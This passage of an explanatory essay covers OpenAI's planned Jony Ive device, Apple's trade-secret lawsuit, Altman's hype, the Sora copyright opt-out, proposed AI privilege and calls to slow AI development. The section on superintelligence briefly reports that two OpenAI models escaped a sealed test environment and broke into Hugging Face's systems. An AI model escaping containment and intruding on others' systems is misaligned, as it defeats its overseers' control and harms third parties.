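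An old friend of Ive's told Forlini and Herrera that Ive feels some responsibility for what the iPhone did to people. That motive fits awkwardly with Sora, OpenAI's endless video feed for phones. Sora's downloads peaked in the same month that OpenAI was promising a calmer alternative to the phone.

### Why OpenAI wants to get around the phone

The device is part of the expansion into new products that Herrman's December column attributed to OpenAI losing its lead. Forlini and Herrera give a similar explanation. They say hardware could tie customers to OpenAI's models even when those are no better than a competitor's, and would stop other companies from blocking OpenAI's access to those customers. Google is the clearest example, since it controls Android and makes Gemini. However, Altman considers Apple his greatest long-term rival, according to Fortune (2025).

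Tony Fadell, who worked with Ive at Apple and helped create the iPod and iPhone, thinks OpenAI wants its own device mainly for the data. Apple's privacy rules limit the data an app can get from a phone's microphones, cameras and other sensors, and an assistant gives better answers when it has more information about its user's surroundings. Fadell told Edwards (2026) in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* that OpenAI therefore has to rebuild those sensors in a product it controls.

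The device would only partly free OpenAI from Apple's rules. Fadell expects a "companion device", like a smartphone without its screen, that sends what it picks up to ChatGPT through the owner's phone, which Apple would still control. A speaker with its own internet connection would depend less on the phone, but it would collect little information about a person who had left the speaker at home.

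Apple's restrictions also protect people who don't want an app listening to them. Those who buy OpenAI's device would choose to give up some of that protection and give their data to a company that now sells advertising. Gary Sheng, who runs an AI agency, told Forlini and Herrera that a beautiful object "does not solve a trust deficit".

### What has appeared so far

OpenAI has not yet shipped a device, but press reports have described one in growing detail. In February 2026, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report of a speaker that would learn about its users and their surroundings, with a lamp also in development and glasses under consideration. In July, Bloomberg's sources described a screenless speaker that would control household appliances, draw on its owner's email and have moving parts meant to make it seem alive, according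 to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (2026). By August, the reported device was doughnut-shaped, about the size of a hockey puck and priced at $300 to $400, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026).

At those prices, OpenAI would have to sell roughly 16 to 22 million speakers to take in the $6.5 billion it paid for io, not counting the cost of making them. Earlier AI gadgets sold poorly. Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, raised $241 million for a voice assistant that clipped onto a shirt. Reviewers found it slow and prone to overheating, and HP bought the company for $116 million and shut the product down.

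Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in January 2026 that the company would unveil its device in the second half of the year. On 26 November, Edwards wrote that nobody outside the company knew what it would look like, and Fadell guessed it might be a phone, a pendant, a pen or a speaker. OpenAI has said it does not expect to ship hardware to customers before the end of February 2027, Stuff reports.

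### Apple's lawsuit

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, io and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, in federal court in northern California. Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple did not sue Ive. It accuses Tan and Liu of taking confidential information about its suppliers and unreleased products, and says OpenAI asked job candidates from Apple about secret projects and told them to bring prototypes to interviews. By Apple's count, more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. Apple calls OpenAI's hardware business "rotten to its core" in its complaint. OpenAI replied that it knew of no evidence for the allegations and had no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

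The court has not decided who is right. On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to hand over some records quickly and allowed Apple to question three people under oath, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Later that month he granted more of Apple's requests, covering OpenAI's recruitment and its employees' use of devices, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported. OpenAI, in turn, told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate and possibly countersue, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

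Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, expects the suit to slow and reshape the hardware project but not end it. OpenAI might have to keep certain employees off the project, redo some engineering or replace a supplier. It already agreed in October not to use the disputed secrets and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026).

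## What Altman says and what he asks for

Altman praised OpenAI's device long before the public could see it, and his earlier hints about coming AI models had caused excitement in much the same way. *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad* (Herrman, 2024) followed online enthusiasts through several weeks of false alarms and considered what OpenAI gained from them.

### The strawberry rumours

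In early August 2024, Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in his garden. "Strawberry" was the rumoured code name for a reasoning system, which works through a problem in steps before answering. VentureBeat reported that his followers on X were giddy and that one asked, "What other clues do we need?" Within minutes, the anonymous account promised AGI, and Altman then replied to it, unprompted.

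Altman's reply to the account persuaded people who might otherwise have dismissed it. Marie Haynes, a search-engine consultant, wondered how the head of OpenAI would be comfortable encouraging a troll. She later wrote that the account had also followed her and recommended her to its readers. The release dates it predicted passed without a release, and a Reddit forum devoted to the singularity (the theoretical point at which AI improves itself beyond human control) banned any mention of the account.

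The enthusiasts then began to suspect that Lily Ashwood, a fluent speaker in live audio discussions on X, was an unreleased OpenAI model. They found "Ilya", as in Ilya Sutskever, in the middle of her name. Ashwood said she was a single mother from Massachusetts and made a video poking fun at the affair, which some listeners took as further proof that she was a machine.

Herrman blamed both the crowd and the company that kept it guessing. In the column's online version, Intelligencer's *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad*, he described OpenAI's mixture of grand claims about human-level AI, cryptic posts from employees and secrecy about products. People who have heard that something enormous is coming, but not what or when, will look for clues, and strangers will supply them. Herrman thought this hype benefited OpenAI materially, since investors were growing sceptical and GPT-4 was getting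 old. He wrote that whether the company was close to building what it promised was "another matter entirely".

Business Insider compared the enthusiasts to pop fans, who had recently convinced themselves that Beyoncé would perform at the Democratic convention. Fans can produce rumours like that without the star's help. OpenAI could likewise benefit from the frenzy without having planned it, and Herrman's argument doesn't depend on whether it did.

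The code name referred to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The company released it on 12 September 2024, while Herrman's column was still on newsstands. The enthusiasts had been right that the photograph meant something, but they were wrong about almost everything else. The model was not AGI, though other leading companies soon adopted the same approach.

Altman has sometimes tried to calm his followers. In January 2025, when a rumour spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, he told them to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). He denied that OpenAI had already built AGI but did not withdraw his claim, made two weeks earlier, that the company was confident it knew how to.

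### Unlimited money

In an autumn 2025 column, Herrman likened OpenAI's legal demands to its requests for unlimited money. That August, Altman had told reporters over dinner to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres, Fortune (2025) reported. By December, the company had more than $1 trillion in spending commitments to meet, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025).

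In November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, floated a "federal backstop", which suggested that the government might step in if the company's finances faltered. Leicht recounts in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that Altman retreated from the idea, though David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already responded to it.

When OpenAI seeks money or changes to the law, it asks other people to give something up now for benefits it expects later. Investors can turn Altman down, but a change in copyright or evidence law would bind illustrators and grieving families who never agreed to it.

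### Copyright and the Sora opt-out

In late September 2025, OpenAI told studios and talent agencies that the new Sora would generate copyrighted material unless the owners objected, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's New Video Generator Would Require Copyright Owners to Opt Out* (2025). Companies normally ask the owner before using a cartoon character. Cartoon Brew reported that owners could not exclude all their works at once and might have to list them case by case, but that Sora would need permission to use real people. Slashdot relayed a different account from two sources, who said actors would also have to opt out. OpenAI disputed that account.

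A year earlier, OpenAI had courted Hollywood. This time, according to Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*, it informed the studios tersely a week before the launch, partly because it feared leaks. That left a large studio very little time to go through its catalogue, and an independent animator might not have heard of the policy at all.

Herrman objected that the opt-out treated open questions of fair use as settled. Fair use is the American rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used and the effect on its market. An opt-out makes sense only if the use is lawful until the owner objects. By adopting one, OpenAI assumed the answer it wanted from the courts and left owners to protect their own characters.

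OpenAI has a serious argument about training, the stage at which a model learns from existing works. It maintains that training is fair use and that it offers an opt-out "because it's the right thing to do", as quoted in Thurrott's *We Need to Discuss OpenAI’s Response to the New York Times*. In a post on the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI pointed out that the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Israel also have laws permitting training on copyrighted material. On this view, a model learns general patterns from a work, much as a student does, and does not sell copies of it.

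American judges had partly accepted that argument by the time Herrman wrote. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not shown harm to the market for their books, but he warned that other authors might succeed with better evidence. Both were trial-court decisions, and their reasoning differed so much that they left the law unsettled.

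Those cases were about books used in training. Whether Sora's output infringes copyright is a separate question. *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (Barkin, 2025) mentions a clip that put Ronald McDonald in the dating show *Love Is Blind*. Some such clips might qualify as parody. But Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, expected many videos of cartoon characters to infringe copyright and said OpenAI was inviting "quite a lot" of lawsuits, according to CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025). Herrman's objection is therefore stronger against the clips than against the training.

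In a submission to a British government consultation, OpenAI had itself argued that opt-outs work badly, citing Europe's lack of clear, scalable technical standards for them. It was asking Britain for a broad exception that would let developers train on copyrighted works without any opt-out. It had also promised a tool called Media Manager, which would let creators say whether their work could be used for training. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, doubted that the tool would resolve the dispute, and OpenAI missed its target of having it ready by 2025.

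The Sora opt-out lasted three days. Users had filled the app with clips of a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu, and Altman announced that OpenAI would "let rightsholders decide how to proceed". Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* that he had to explain the reversal at a company event days later. Under the new policy, OpenAI promised owners a say in whether and how Sora used their characters, according to Jackson (2025) in *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. Che Chang, OpenAI's legal chief, said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* that he tells his team it won't get everything "a hundred percent perfect".

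OpenAI next sought a licence from Disney, in the agreement that collapsed when Sora closed. It had accepted that it needed permission to show famous characters, at least from owners large enough to sue, but it conceded nothing about training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI on training, finding that its models had memorised German song lyrics, which infringed the songwriters' rights. The ruling applied German law, which has no general fair-use defence.

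### AI privilege

Altman's other demand, AI privilege, grew out of a copyright case. The New York Times had sued OpenAI, and in the spring of 2025 the court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output as possible evidence, including private chats that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. Altman objected in June and proposed that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. On 9 October the court lifted the order for future chats. The logs already saved remained accessible, and OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged, according to Willison (2025).

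A privilege is stronger than a promise of privacy because it lets a person withhold a conversation, and stop the other party from disclosing it, even when a court wants it as evidence. Herrman argued that AI privilege would shield OpenAI while leaving it with little responsibility for harm. Doctors and lawyers, who unlike chatbots are licensed, accept heavy duties in return for their clients' confidence. They can lose their licences, clients can sue them for malpractice, and a therapist may have to act if a patient threatens to kill someone.

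How far the privilege would protect OpenAI depends on who holds it. With lawyers and doctors, it belongs to the client or patient, who can waive it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Under a rule modelled on medical privilege, his parents could probably still have used those conversations. They would have had more trouble obtaining other users' chats as evidence that the company knew of a pattern. The New York Times would have had the same trouble searching users' chats for copies of its articles. Herrman's objection therefore holds even if only users hold the privilege, though it would be stronger if OpenAI held it.

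Herrman granted that the privacy question is real. Millions of people who had no part in the newspaper's lawsuit lost the ability to permanently delete a conversation. Someone asking about an abortion, a debt or a violent husband may have nobody else to ask, and may stay silent if a prosecutor or an employer's lawyer could read the exchange. That fear is the usual justification for medical and legal privilege, and it also applies when people confide in software.

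Some lawyers propose a narrower privilege. It could cover only conversations in which a person seeks medical, legal or emotional help, and it could lapse, as attorney-client privilege does, when someone uses the chatbot to plan a crime. Lawmakers could also attach duties to it, such as responding to signs that a user may be suicidal. This would answer much of Herrman's objection, but it would be awkward to apply. People discuss recipes and divorces in the same chat, and somebody would have to read the chat to decide which parts the privilege covered.

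None of these versions would by itself limit what OpenAI does with conversations. Privilege keeps evidence from courts and opponents. A company could still use a privileged chat to choose an advertisement unless another law forbade it, while a lawyer who used a client's secrets that way would face serious consequences.

The courts have not adopted Altman's idea. In November 2025, the magistrate judge in the newspaper's case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. In February, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer and that its terms gave the defendant little reason to expect confidentiality. He left open whether the exchanges might have been privileged if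 a lawyer had told the defendant to use Claude.

### Superintelligence and slowing down

Altman's predictions have grown bolder since the strawberry rumours. In June 2025 he wrote in the essay "The Gentle Singularity", "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked him for publishing it but accused him of trying to persuade readers that all would be well. Zvi thought Altman was playing down the technology's danger, not exaggerating its power.

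On a podcast in July 2026, Altman said that we are "like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) disputes his claim, and an expert quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the breach did not prove it. Whether Altman is right depends largely on how the singularity is defined. In the same interview, he described a continuing exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026). That is a much easier standard to meet than the self-improving, uncontrollable AI in Herrman's 2024 definition.

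He also named transistors and electricity as the main physical limits on OpenAI's plans, and said the company had badly underestimated how much computing power it would need. His forecast of abundant superintelligence is therefore also an argument for building data centres, though it could still be correct. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Investors who took Altman's promises of much stronger models seriously in 2024 were better informed than those who dismissed them as salesmanship. Herrman had not ruled this out, because he said only that the talk was useful to OpenAI.

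Intelligencer's *Worried About AI?*, a "Screen Time" column from the spring of 2026, applies similar reasoning to warnings. It responds to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited access to trusted partners. According to the column, AI companies "keep creating problems only they can solve". Mythos posed a real danger and also created new demand for Anthropic's help.

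OpenAI has faced the same suspicion over its policy proposals. In April 2026, Altman said superintelligence was big enough to need a "New Deal", and critics called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to a headline on Fortune's *OpenAI* page. The same week, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman asked the public to calm the debate, and Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* condemned the violence but asked who had made the debate so heated.

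By the summer, Altman was saying he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to support an international way of pacing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so each waits for an agreement, even if all would prefer a slower race. In September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). By the next day, he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both calling for a slowdown, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

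Critics doubted the companies' good faith. "They could just stop," a former Microsoft executive wrote in response to the letter, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The prisoner's dilemma is a partial answer to this objection, since one company's pause might change little except who leads. A New York State Assembly member told Axios that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. The dilemma is no answer to that criticism, because supporting a binding law would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage when its American competitors would have to obey the same law.

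In *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argues that attention to executives' opinions and moral character suits their companies because it replaces discussion of regulating them. Her argument also applies to columnists who study Altman's statements closely, though Herrman's column on OpenAI's legal demands was about rules. In early October, as the industry signed President Trump's voluntary safety pact, Altman said the world should accept some "bad things" happening with AI, according to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. Courts cannot enforce a voluntary pact if a company later abandons it.
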